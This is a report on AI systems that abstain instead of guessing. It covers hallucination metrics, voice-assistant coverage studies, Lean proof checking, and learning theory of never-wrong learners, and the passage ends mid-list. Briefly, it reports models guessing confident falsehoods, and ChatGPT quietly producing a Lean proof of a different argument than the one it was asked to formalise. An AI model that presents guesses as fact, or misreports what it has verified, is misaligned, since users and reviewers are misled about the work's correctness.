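# AI systems that abstain instead of guessing: which exist, how accurate they are, and what they cost in usefulness

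## The claim and the measures needed to test it

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models, and they answer questions in fluent prose whether or not the answer is right. Researchers call a plausible but false statement that a system presents as fact a hallucination. For example, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

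DeepSeek-V3 could have abstained, which means declining to answer because it lacked the knowledge. The simplest way to abstain is to say "I don't know." People often claim that it is easy to build a simple system that never states a falsehood, as long as it is allowed to abstain.

The strongest form of the claim is that ignorance alone never forces a system to state a falsehood, because it can answer any question with "I don't know." OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post about the Kalai paper, takes nearly this position. It says hallucinations are not inevitable, because a language model can abstain when uncertain, and adds that this may be easier for a small model. A model that knows no Māori can decline every question in Māori, while one that knows some has to estimate how likely each answer is to be right. Kalai and colleagues also sketch a design that combines a question-answer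 database with a calculator and replies "I don't know" to everything else.

If that is right, chatbots hallucinate because of how developers build, train and grade them, and a lack of knowledge doesn't make hallucination unavoidable. How significant this is depends on what "never" means, what counts as abstaining, and how many questions the error-free system leaves unanswered.

### Three senses of "never"

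"Never hallucinates" can mean that a system's design makes false answers impossible, that a statistical guarantee limits how often they occur, or that the system gave few or none on a test.

A program that only returns entries from a table cannot, by construction, invent one, however strange or hostile the question. It can still give a wrong answer if the table contains an error, such as a wrong birthday. Some researchers define hallucination as text not grounded in the training data or the prompt, which would exclude a faithfully copied error. This report counts such an error as a hallucination because the reader still ends up with a falsehood.

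Statistical guarantees are weaker than a claim of "never," because they limit errors without ruling them out. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) presented an algorithm that takes a trained image classifier and adds a rule for rejecting some images, so that the error rate among the accepted ones stays under a chosen limit. A limit of 1% permits one wrong answer in every hundred accepted images. The guarantee holds with high probability rather than certainty, because there is a small chance that the sample used to set the rule was misleading. It also covers only inputs from the same source as that sample.

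Most published figures on language models are more limited still, since they only count a system's errors on a set of questions. If a system answers *n* randomly drawn questions without a mistake, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* at the usual 95% confidence level, or about three errors per thousand after a thousand correct answers. The answer key may also be wrong. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. They gave 1,000 of the questions to an additional annotator, examined the disagreements, and estimated that about 3% of the benchmark was defective. In one case, reputable sources gave different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the US Naval Reserve. A system that answered every question correctly could therefore still have a few per cent of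 its answers marked wrong.

### What counts as abstaining

*Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the research, uses "abstention" more broadly, for any refusal to answer. It groups the reasons for abstaining into three categories: the query (ambiguous, incomplete, or beyond what anyone could know), the model's own lack of knowledge, and human values, including refusals for safety or privacy. A chatbot that refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent may have the full answer, so a safety refusal doesn't show what the system does when it lacks a fact. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the kinds of abstention are not fully separate inside the models. Each kind had its own direction in a model's internal activity, but pushing along one direction also changed how often the model abstained for the other reasons.

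Questions without an answer complicate measurement because even an all-knowing system should decline them. SimpleQA tries to exclude them by accepting only questions with a single undisputed answer, so nearly every abstention on it concerns a fact the system could in principle have known.

SimpleQA gives no credit for hedging, which means attaching a doubt to an answer. One sample question is which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 men's World Cup, and the correct answer is Wout Weghorst. A reply that names Weghorst and then adds Virgil van Dijk, with a remark about not being totally sure, counts as incorrect. Without this rule, a system could attach a probability to every guess and never, strictly speaking, assert anything false. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a model saying it is "1/365 certain" that Kalai's birthday is March 7th, which they call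 unnatural.

A system can also avoid a wrong answer by being vague. "Sometime in autumn" would have been a true and somewhat useful answer about Kalai's birthday. SimpleQA has no separate grade for such answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test of factual recall from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, grades answers "partially correct" if they are accurate but at the wrong level of detail, such as 25 where the key has 24.8.

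Asking the user for clarification is a separate case, because the exchange may still end in an answer. Jackson and colleagues count a request for more context as "not attempted", just as they do "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues concede that sorting replies into right, wrong and "I don't know" is a "false trichotomy", but most of the available numbers are based on it.

### The measures, worked on two models

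Coverage is the share of all questions that a system answers. Accuracy is the share of all questions that it answers correctly, so abstentions count as not correct, and error rate is the share of all questions that it answers wrongly. Selective risk is the share of the answers given that are wrong, which equals the error rate divided by coverage. The term "selective risk" comes from research on classifiers that may reject an input, where *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) treats coverage and selective risk as the two core measures. Wei and colleagues instead report the percentage of the answers given that are correct, "correct given attempted", which equals 100% minus selective risk.

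Artificial Analysis also uses a ratio it calls the hallucination rate, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partly correct answers and abstentions.

Other publishers define "hallucination rate" differently. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document for that family of models, uses the term for the error rate on SimpleQA and, elsewhere, for the percentage of factual claims that contain an error. Anyone comparing two published hallucination rates has to check the denominators first.

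The system card gives SimpleQA results, without web access, for gpt-5-thinking-mini, a small model released in August 2025, and for its predecessor, o4-mini. OpenAI's post a month later added the abstention rates, which were 52% for gpt-5-thinking-mini and 1% for o4-mini. The other measures are calculated from these figures. The last column shows a system that answers "I don't know" to every question.

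| Measure | Calculation | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini | Always "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | answers given ÷ all questions | 48% | 99% | 0% |
| Accuracy | right ÷ all questions | 22% | 24% | 0% |
| Error rate | wrong ÷ all questions | 26% | 75% | 0% |
| Selective risk | wrong ÷ answers given | 54% | 76% | undefined |
| Hallucination rate (Artificial Analysis) | wrong ÷ all responses not fully correct | 33% | 99% | 0% |

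o4-mini achieves slightly higher accuracy than the newer model by guessing nearly every time, and three quarters of all its replies are false. The newer model cut the error rate by about two thirds and lost only two points of accuracy, which is a real improvement. But even though it abstained on half the questions, 26 of every 48 answers it gave were wrong. Wei and colleagues recorded a worse result in 2024 for Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, which abstained on 75% of SimpleQA questions and got about 79% of its remaining answers wrong.

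These rates do not describe everyday use, because SimpleQA is deliberately hard. It includes only questions that at least one of four responses from OpenAI's own models got wrong.

Some of gpt-5-thinking-mini's improvement over o4-mini would have come simply from answering fewer questions. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* that withholding answers at random lowers the hallucination rate without improving any decision. If half of o4-mini's answers were discarded at random, its error rate would drop from 75% to about 38%, and Artificial Analysis's measure would drop from 99% to about 43%. Selective risk would stay at 76%, because the remaining answers would be no better than before. If random discarding reduced o4-mini's coverage to gpt-5-thinking-mini's 48%, o4-mini would have about 12 right and 36 wrong answers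 per hundred questions, compared with 22 right and 26 wrong for gpt-5-thinking-mini. The newer model clearly does better than random discarding would, but these totals don't show whether it chooses better when to abstain or answers better in the first place.

The measures can also rank two systems in opposite orders. OpenAI's system card includes two more models from the same family: the larger gpt-5-thinking, which got 55% right and 40% wrong, and the very small gpt-5-thinking-nano, which got 11% right and 31% wrong. If the rest are counted as abstentions, selective risk is about 42% for the larger model and 74% for the smaller, while the Artificial Analysis hallucination rate is about 89% for the larger and 35% for the smaller. The nano model fails to answer most questions correctly and usually abstains on those, but when it does answer, it is wrong about three times in four. Low hallucination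 rates on current leaderboards therefore call for caution. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists Gemini 4 Argon, a Google model, as the lowest at 4%, but that figure alone doesn't show how many questions the model answered.

Combining the measures into one score does not remove the difficulty. Wei and colleagues compute an F-score, the harmonic mean of accuracy and "correct given attempted". A system that answers every question and gets 30% right scores 30%. A system that gets 19% of all questions right, but 80% of those it attempts, scores about the same, though few people would call the two equally trustworthy.

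Zhang and colleagues give an example in which one model answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while another answers 80% and gets 90% right. The first makes far fewer errors (0.05% of all questions against 8%), but the second gives far more correct answers (72% against 4.95%). Neither comparison shows which model abstains better, because the second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions on which it was most confident. Systems should therefore be compared at the same coverage, the share of questions they answer. Some systems have an adjustable confidence threshold and abstain when their estimated probability of being right falls below it. Varying the threshold produces a risk-coverage curve, which plots selective risk (the error rate among answered questions) against coverage. A model trained to abstain typically provides only one point on that plot.

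### The system that always abstains

A one-line program that returns "I don't know" to every question is guaranteed by construction to make no errors, which meets the most demanding sense of "never". The claim as people usually put it is therefore true of this program, even though the program is useless. Kalai and colleagues call such a model degenerate. They add the proviso that "I don't know" must not itself count as an error, which is reasonable for a program that contains no facts. The program's coverage is zero, and its selective risk, which would indicate how far a user can trust its answers, is undefined because it is zero divided by zero.

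Scoring rules can rank a program that abstains from every question above models that answer. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses L points, the error penalty. With L set at 1 and scores multiplied by 100, gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −4 on SimpleQA and o4-mini scores −51, both below the 0 that a program would get by always abstaining. Jackson and colleagues, who use the same penalty on their own test, acknowledge that in November 2025 a model that always abstained would have placed 4th among the 36 they tested. By the October 2026 version, the leading score had risen to 54, and such a model would no longer come near the top.

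The ranking depends on L, the penalty for a wrong answer. On the SimpleQA figures, gpt-5-thinking-mini scores better than abstaining on every question only if L is below about 0.85 of a point, and o4-mini only if L is below 0.32. o4-mini is more accurate, but it outscores gpt-5-thinking-mini only if L is below 0.04. The newer model is therefore the better choice if a wrong answer does even slight harm, but neither is worth using on questions this hard if a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good.

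An error count of zero therefore means little without a coverage figure. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* describes two ways to pose the problem, which are to maximize coverage under a ceiling on selective risk or to minimize risk at a required level of coverage. The claim becomes worth testing in the first form, with the ceiling at or very near zero, because the system must then avoid errors at a coverage someone would want. Coverage also depends on what users ask. For example, a table of the chemical elements answers every question about chemical symbols but almost none of the questions people type into a chatbot.

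## Systems that cannot guess: databases, calculators, quotation and checked proofs

Kalai and colleagues offer a question-answer database with a calculator attached as a counterexample to several researchers' claim that hallucinations are inevitable. The database covers a fixed set of questions, such as the chemical symbol for gold, and the calculator handles well-formed sums such as 3 + 8. If the user's question matched a stored one, the program would return the stored answer. Otherwise it would try to read the text as a calculation, and if that failed, it would output "I don't know."

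If someone enters Ag, the symbol for silver, next to gold, every user who asks will get the same wrong answer.

A stored answer can also go out of date. For *Rating the Smarts of the Digital Personal Assistants in 2019* (2019), the marketing agency Perficient asked voice assistants when the Boston Bruins last won the Stanley Cup, an ice hockey trophy. Apple's Siri described the final series as tied at three games each. That was true until St. Louis won the seventh game on 12 June 2019, but the testers asked on 5 October.

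Finally, the program may match the question to the wrong entry. In 2017, the agency asked Google search whether a cocona is a fruit or a vegetable. Google recognised the word, which names a rare Peruvian fruit, but answered about coconuts, according to Perficient's *Rating the Smarts of the Digital Personal Assistants in 2017* (2017). Amazon's Alexa answered a question about a pen with information on penicillin.

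In the worst case, these failure rates add up. If 1% of the answers users receive were never true, 1% are out of date and 2% answer a different question, up to 4% can be false.

A designer could require the user's question to match a stored one word for word. This prevents most wrong matches, but "What's gold's symbol?" would go unanswered if the table only has "What is the chemical symbol for gold?" Some wrong matches remain because the same words can mean different things. "How fast does a jaguar go?" could be about an animal or a car. Kalai and colleagues mention a user who asks about phones, meaning land lines, and gets an answer about cellphones. Their definition excludes such errors because it covers only the text of the prompt and the response, but the user still gets the wrong information.

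Arithmetic doesn't go out of date, so the calculator avoids one of these problems, but it still has to interpret its input. The expression 6 ÷ 2(1 + 2) equals 9 or 1 depending on the convention a program follows. The restriction to well-formed calculations excludes such expressions, so the program has to answer "I don't know" to them.

### Answer engines and the older voice assistants

Wolfram|Alpha, a public website since 2009, does much the same on a large scale. It translates a typed question into a formal query and computes the result from curated data and built-in algorithms. If the translation fails, it displays a message that it does not understand. It also shows how it interpreted the question, which helps a user spot a wrong match. The translation is the weak point. Siri passed some of its questions to Wolfram|Alpha, and Eric Enge, who ran the 2017 test, thought that one of Siri's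 replies, which was largely nonsense, had come from Wolfram|Alpha.

Before companies switched to language models, their voice assistants answered from databases such as Google's Knowledge Graph or read out a passage from a website, and otherwise said something like "Sorry, I don't know that." Enge's agency, first called Stone Temple and later part of Perficient, measured their coverage by asking each one about 5,000 factual questions every year from 2017 to 2019. It counted a question as attempted if the assistant made an overt effort to answer, and an answer as fully correct only if it gave the user everything they had asked for. A birth date in reply to "How old is Abraham Lincoln?" was therefore not fully correct.

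The 2017 figures below come from the first of these studies. For 2018, Perficient's *Rating the Smarts of the Digital Personal Assistants in 2018* (2018) gives the figures for Microsoft's Cortana and the coverage figure for Siri, and Statista's *Smart Assistants Are Getting Smarter* gives the rest. The last column is the product of the other two.

| System | Coverage | Fully correct, of the answers given | Accuracy |
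|---|---|---|---|
| Google search, 2017 | 74.3% | 97.4% | 72% |
| Google Assistant on Google Home, 2017 | 68.1% | 90.6% | 62% |
| Cortana, 2017 | 56.5% | 81.9% | 46% |
| Siri, 2017 | 21.7% | 62.2% | 13% |
| Alexa, 2017 | 20.7% | 87.0% | 18% |
| Google Assistant on a phone, 2018 | 77.2% | about 95% | 73% |
| Cortana, 2018 | 64.5% | 92.1% | 59% |
| Siri, 2018 | 40.7% | about 80% | 33% |

In a 2018 test by Enge's team, Google Assistant on a phone left fewer than a quarter of the questions unanswered, and about one in twenty of its answers was not fully correct. That error rate is far lower than gpt-5-thinking-mini's 54% selective risk on SimpleQA, but Enge's team asked about everyday facts and did not try to trick the assistants, whereas SimpleQA is designed to be hard.

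Enge's category of answers that fell short includes false answers, but also partial answers, jokes, and replies about something close to what the user wanted. The trade publication CIO Dive reported that in 2018 Siri and Alexa answered incorrectly a little over 3% of the time, and Cortana and Google Assistant less than 1%. About 20 of every 100 answers Siri gave were not fully correct, but only 7 or 8 were incorrect, even if the 3% refers to all questions and not just those attempted.

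However, the study did not count misheard questions as attempted, on the grounds that they showed a weakness in language rather than knowledge. An answer to a misheard question is still wrong for the user, so the published figures understate how often spoken questions led to wrong replies.

Comparisons between years also need care, because the 2018 study puts Siri's coverage for 2017 at 31.4%, while the figure published at the time was 21.7%. Alexa's coverage rose from 19.8% to 53.0% in a year, which is too large an increase for such revisions to explain, and the share of its answers that were fully correct fell only slightly. A larger table can therefore raise coverage a great deal with little loss of accuracy, at least while there are common questions left to add.

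In 2019 the share of fully correct answers fell for every assistant the agency had tested the year before. Search Engine Land noted that Cortana's share fell the most and suggested that this might be because it tried to answer more questions. MediaPost (2019) reported that Cortana attempted about 80% of questions and gave fully correct answers to 52% of those, though its account of the charts contains some evident errors. If both figures are right, Cortana answered about 42% of all questions correctly, down from 59%. Attempting more questions cannot by itself reduce the number of right answers, so Cortana must also have done worse on questions it had handled before, unless the questions or grading had changed.

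Enge's team judged that nearly all the wrong answers were obviously wrong to the listener. For example, when someone asked Siri who voiced Darth Vader, it listed films featuring the character. None of the errors was like "There are 2.7 centimeters in an inch", which a user could easily believe because the true figure is 2.54. A listener who doesn't follow ice hockey might well have believed Siri about the Bruins, but the team's judgement fits the way these assistants worked, since a reply retrieved for the wrong question is usually about a visibly different subject. This report counts an error as a hallucination only if it is plausible, so most of these would not qualify.

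### Quoting a source word for word

The assistants also read out featured snippets, which are answers taken from a third party's web page, usually with the source named. These made up 14.3% of Siri's answers in 2017 and 23.0% in 2018. Snippets increase coverage because the assistant can look up answers across the whole web. In the 2017 study, assistants that could not draw on a crawl of the web lagged far behind in this type of answer.

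Nobody has checked the entries in such a table, though. A system that only quotes can guarantee that a page contains certain words, but not that the words are true. Naming the source leaves the user to judge that, and the user may be hearing the answer through a speaker and is unlikely to look the source up.

Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that repeats a random passage from an error-free training text never errs. Such a model is useless, because its output does not depend on the question. A useful quoting system has to choose a passage that answers the question, and it can choose the wrong one even if every passage in its collection is true.

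A system can copy a true sentence faithfully and still not answer the question. Asked whether the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, it might return "Many people believe that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon," even though the next sentence on the page may say that they are mistaken. Siri's reply about the Bruins had a similar fault, besides being out of date. It gave the last game the team had won in a Stanley Cup series, not the date of their last championship.

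Whether such a reply counts as a falsehood depends on what one takes the system to have asserted. The quotation about the Great Wall is true as a sentence, but as an answer to a yes-or-no question it is a wrong "yes." The second reading is more consistent with counting a faithfully copied error as a hallucination, since in both cases the user comes to believe something false. On that reading, verbatim quotation rules out invented text but does not meet the strict sense of "never." Quoting longer passages would reduce the risk but give the user more to read.

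### Releasing only proofs that a checker accepts

In mathematics, a system can produce new answers and still withhold the wrong ones. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs so that a computer can check them. Its core, the kernel, checks that each step of a proof follows from the rules and from what came before. If any step fails, Lean rejects the proof. An author can leave a gap with the keyword "sorry", but the gap stays visible and the proof is incomplete.

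A developer can attach any source of proofs to this checker, however unreliable. *Aristotle* (2025) describes a system built this way by Harmonic, a company that develops AI for mathematics. The system gave correct formal solutions to five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Harmonic counts a problem as solved only if the system produces a complete Lean proof with no unsound axioms or, for geometry, a machine-verified solution from a separate solver. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 had reached silver-medal level with formal solutions a year earlier.

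Aristotle's search starts from a statement to prove and the facts available for proving it. A large language model proposes a step in Lean, and Lean either executes it or reports an error. Each goal needs only one successful step, but that step may replace it with several smaller goals, all of which need proofs. The search follows the most promising steps first. Among the goals a step produces, it tackles the hardest first, because the proof fails if any of them fails. It also tries to prove the opposite of each goal so that it can drop false ones early.

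For harder problems, a second component writes an informal proof in ordinary language, breaks it into short lemmas, translates these into Lean, and corrects the translations using Lean's error messages. If the theorem remains unproved, the component revises the list of lemmas and the search runs again. Harmonic concedes that there are gaps in the informal proofs and mistakes in the translated lemmas. A mistranslated lemma may be false or useless, which wastes time, but the system still reports success only when it has a complete proof of the final theorem.

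When Aristotle fails to complete a proof, it marks the gaps. *LeanMarathon* (2026) reports a test in which the developers of LeanMarathon, a rival system, gave Aristotle two research papers to formalise, along with the statements to prove. On the first, Aristotle ran for more than 40 hours and delivered 751 lines of Lean with two gaps, at what it described in its report as the paper's "deepest mathematical content." On the second, after more than 24 hours, it delivered 24 lines whose only theorem was left unproved. Neither attempt ended in a false proof. LeanMarathon closed every gap, with 8,513 lines for the first paper and 3,988 for the second. The developers chose the test and had an interest in the result, but it clearly shows that two systems with the same checker can differ greatly in coverage.

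On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model without applying the filter to all of them. The manuscripts were grouped into 372 families of related results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems. About 42% of the main results had a Lean formalisation, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). OpenAI warned that some of the results without one might contain errors.

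The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. A sign error had invalidated a central argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). OpenAI also revised 14 others, with changes ranging from repairing proofs to correcting an outdated citation. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, thought the company should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the unformalised manuscripts, which are the majority, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

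If OpenAI had released only checked results, it would have held back more than half of its results, including many that are probably right. If each family stands for one problem, the model produced a result for very roughly 9% of the 4,000 problems and a checked result for 4%. Low figures are unsurprising because these were research questions. Sutherland has asked OpenAI to also publish the problems the model failed to solve, which would allow a better estimate of coverage.

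Lean proofs also take extra work. For its proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, OpenAI reported about 88 hours of searching and 17 hours of formalisation and checking, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. That adds about a fifth to the time, which suggests that the extra time alone need not prevent the other results from being checked. However, one example doesn't show how hard they would be to formalise.

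### A valid proof of the wrong statement

Lean can check that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means what its readers think. For instance, Lean defines subtraction on the natural numbers to stop at zero, so it accepts a proof that 2 − 3 = 0. The proof is valid under that definition, but a reader who assumes ordinary subtraction would wrongly believe that Lean had verified the equation in the ordinary sense.

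One safeguard is for people to write the statements. *Machine-Verifying Toom-Cook Multiplication with Integer Evaluation Points* (2026), a project on a method for multiplying large numbers, gave Aristotle Lean code with the lemmas stated and the proofs missing. Aristotle filled in proofs without changing the rest. The researchers still had to state the lemmas correctly, but Aristotle could not replace them with easier ones.

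A correct formal statement does not guarantee that the written argument is correct either. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, tested this with the simple claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave ChatGPT, running GPT-6 Astra, a wrong proof that factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked for that argument in Lean. The chatbot returned a valid Lean proof based on the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). That is a good result for someone who only wants to know whether the claim is true, but it would have misled a student who wanted to know whether their own proof was right.

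Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's claimed proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can break down in finite time. One lemma in the written paper bounds a function's derivatives up to order *m* using another function's derivatives up to order *m* + 4. The closest Lean result needs derivatives up to order *m* + 5, so it proves less. Another bound in the Lean version has a different form and derivation. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong, only that the Lean code does not verify it.

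Anders Hansen, one of the three, thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. If so, mathematicians can rely on the theorem, but anyone trying to learn from the written paper has no machine check of its steps.

Using another program to check the translation would not fully solve this. Bastounis and colleagues argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which is to decide whether any given program will ever stop and which no algorithm can solve. Their result concerns all possible texts, so it doesn't prevent an expert from checking one particular theorem. To establish what Lean has verified, the expert needs to read only the statement and its definitions, which is far less than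 the whole formalisation. But the guarantee then depends on a person reading them correctly.

### How simple these systems are

A table with a calculator is as simple as the popular claim suggests. In theorem proving, the checker is "dumb" in that it follows fixed rules, but the search that supplies it with proofs is not. Aristotle uses a large language model that Harmonic trained on proofs found by earlier searches. At the Olympiad, Harmonic retrained the model on the model's own attempts at the problems it had not yet solved.

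Aristotle's geometry solver includes Yuclid, a program that applies fixed rules of deduction and algebra to a diagram until nothing new follows. On a standard set of 30 geometry problems, it solves 17 (57%) and runs out of new deductions on the other 13, all in about 0.4 seconds on a single processor core. It doesn't use a language model, but it only works on plane geometry problems that someone has already put into formal terms.

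The safety of a checked-proof system does not depend on the quality of its search. If a random text generator replaced Aristotle's model, Lean would still accept no invalid proofs, but the system would hardly ever prove anything interesting. Higher coverage requires better search, and so far the best results have come from large models.

Proof checking also doesn't work for most of what people ask. A checker can only verify answers that follow from stated assumptions, and a fact such as Adam Kalai's birthday doesn't. To supply such a fact, a system needs either a stored entry or some way of learning from examples.

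## Learning without ever being wrong: what theory allows and what it costs

Researchers in learning theory, the mathematical study of what programs can infer from data, showed in the 1980s that a system that learns from examples does not have to guess to answer questions the examples did not cover.

*Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully* (Rivest and Sloan, 1988) describes a learner that studies labelled examples and then outputs a program that answers "Yes", "No" or "I don't know". Rivest and Sloan call the learner reliable if the program's "Yes" and "No" answers are always correct. A program that always abstained would pass that test, so they also require the learner to be useful, meaning that with probability at least 1 − δ, the program says "I don't know" on at most a share ε of the inputs. The user chooses δ and ε.

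If the learner happens to get an unrepresentative sample, its program will abstain too often, but the answers it gives will still be right. Under a statistical guarantee, by contrast, an unrepresentative sample can cause extra errors.

### Answering only where every surviving rule agrees

The learner starts with a list of candidate rules, called hypotheses, and assumes that one of them is true. Each labelled example eliminates the hypotheses that get it wrong, so the true one always survives. When a new question arrives, the learner checks what answer each surviving hypothesis gives. If they all agree, their answer is right, because the true hypothesis is among them. If any two disagree, the learner abstains.

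Suppose exam scores run from 0 to 1 and the program does not know the pass mark. It sees *n* past scores, each correctly labelled "pass" or "fail". If the highest failing score is 0.614 and the lowest passing score is 0.631, the pass mark lies between them. The program can safely fail everyone up to 0.614 and pass everyone from 0.631 upwards, and it says "I don't know" about scores in the gap.

If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the distance from the pass mark to the nearest known score averages about 1/(*n* + 1) on each side. The gap is therefore about 2/(*n* + 1) wide on average, or slightly less if the pass mark is close to either end of the scale. The program abstains on about 2% of new students with 99 examples and about 0.2% with 999.

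When *n* is 99, a program that guessed the pass mark to be in the middle of the gap would misjudge about 0.5% of students on average. The never-wrong program avoids those errors, but it also abstains on another 1.5% of students whom the guesser would have judged correctly. It gives up three right answers for every error it avoids, which is worthwhile only if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than three times the credit for a right one (an error penalty L above 3).

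The program's answers stay right even if next year's scores follow a different pattern, as long as the pass mark is the same. But its coverage could change. If most of the new students score between 0.614 and 0.631, it will abstain on most of them.

*On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) studies this trade-off between coverage and accuracy for many kinds of rules. When the labels contain no errors and the true rule is among the candidates, the same unanimity test gives a perfect selective classifier, one that is never wrong when it answers. How often it answers depends on the candidate rules and on how the inputs are distributed.

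Rivest and Sloan use the test for concepts that are too complicated to learn in one step, such as who counts as a dependant for US income tax. A teacher first gives examples of a simpler concept, such as "my child or my parent", and the learner keeps every formula that fits them. In later lessons, the learner discards any example on which the surviving formulas for an earlier concept disagree, so uncertainty from one lesson can't cause an error in the next. The finished program might output "I don't know" for an underage great-great-great-granddaughter whose intervening ancestors have all died, but it would not misclassify her.

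The learner needs this teacher because, under a standard assumption in cryptography, no efficient program can learn every formula of this kind from examples of the final concept alone, even if it is allowed a few errors.

### When the questions come in an awkward order

The 2% figure for the pass mark assumes that new questions come from the same source as the examples. That assumption can fail for a robot exploring a building, because its own movements determine what it sees next. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) proposed a framework for such cases. Questions can come in any order, and the learner must either answer accurately or say "I don't know". When it abstains, it then finds out the answer. The fewer times it abstains in total, the better it has done.

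Suppose scores are now whole numbers from 1 to 100, and the pass mark is 1, so everyone passes. The first student scores 100, the next 99, and so on down. The program has to abstain on the first student because it is possible that nobody passes. After it learns that 100 is a pass, it still can't rule out that 99 is a fail. The same happens at each lower score, so it abstains on all 100 students before it can determine the pass mark.

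A learner that was allowed to make mistakes could always give the answer that most of the remaining hypotheses predict. Each mistake would then eliminate at least half of them. It would start with 101 hypotheses (a pass mark from 1 to 100, or no passes at all), so it could make at most six mistakes, whatever order the examples came in. Avoiding those six mistakes can therefore require up to 100 abstentions.

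### Where coverage collapses

Each new score tends to narrow the gap around a pass mark, but examples can be much less informative about other rules. Suppose a club has 1,000 members and at most one of them has the key to the safe. A program has checked 500 members and found no key. It would make at most one mistake by answering "No" for the other 500, but if it may never be wrong, it has to abstain on all of them, because any one could have the key. Half the questions can therefore go unanswered even when there are few hypotheses, in this case only 1,001.

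Coverage can also stay at zero no matter how many examples there are. Suppose every input is a point on a circle, and the rule is a straight line with "yes" on one side and "no" on the other. If the whole circle is on the "yes" side, always answering "yes" would be correct. But for any new point, there is a line that puts that point on the "no" side and all the earlier ones on the "yes" side. That line fits every example so far, so the never-wrong program can't rule it out and has to abstain on every new point.

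Adding hypotheses to the list can never make the program abstain less, because each new one that fits the training data may disagree with the others. A large neural network can represent far more rules than a straight line can. If a program answered only when every network that fitted the training data agreed, it would probably answer very rarely.

The guarantee also depends on correct labels. In the exam example, suppose the real pass mark is 0.62 and someone records a passing score of 0.625 as a fail. The pass mark now appears to lie between 0.625 and 0.631, so the program will wrongly fail a student who scored 0.622 instead of abstaining. If the mislabelled score is 0.8, no pass mark fits all the data, and the program has nothing to base its predictions on. The same problem arises if there was never a single pass mark, for example because different subjects had different ones.

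*Agnostic Selective Classification*, by El-Yaniv and Wiener, gives a weaker guarantee for noisy data. Under certain conditions, the learner's answers match those of the best rule on the list, but that rule may itself be wrong. In the most favourable case, quadrupling the number of examples halves the bound on the share of withheld answers, whereas it cuts the gap in the noise-free exam example to a quarter. The method also requires finding the rules with the fewest errors on noisy data, which can take an impractical amount of computation.

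### Facts that follow no pattern

Birthdays are a hard case even without noise, because a system can't infer one person's birthday from another's. If the training data don't include someone's birthday, all 365 dates fit the data equally well (ignoring leap years). A system that must never be wrong can only memorise the birthdays it has seen and abstain on the rest.

A method from I. J. Good and Alan Turing can estimate the number of abstentions. If one mention of a birthday were removed from the training data, the system could still give the birthday unless that mention was the only one. The share of mentions that are the only one for that person is therefore a good estimate of how often the next mention will be about someone new, when the system would have to abstain.

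Suppose the data contain a million mentions of birthdays, and 200,000 of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. About 20% of further mentions from the same source will be about someone new, and the memorising system must abstain on those. A bound in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) puts this 20% estimate within about 0.6 percentage points of the true share with 99% probability. With 10,000 mentions, the margin would be about 6 points.

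The system has memorised the birthdays of the 200,000 people mentioned once, so it can answer questions about them. Their number only indicates how many other people are missing from the data. Coverage will be lower than 80% if users ask about obscure people more often than the training text mentions them.

A random guess about an unknown birthday is right once in 365 times, so a system that abstains loses one right answer for every 364 errors it avoids. In the pass mark example, it lost three right answers for every error it avoided. A never-wrong system therefore gives up far fewer right answers per error avoided on facts that follow no pattern than on questions where an educated guess is usually right.

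### The argument that hallucination is inevitable

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, claim to prove that no language model can be free of hallucination. They start from four premises:

1. A language model is a computable function, meaning a program that turns any input text into an output text.
2. Every input has exactly one correct output, given by a "ground truth" function that is also computable.
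3. A model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, there is at least one input for which its output differs from the correct one.
4. The ground truth could be any computable function, and the model learns about it only from examples of inputs and outputs.

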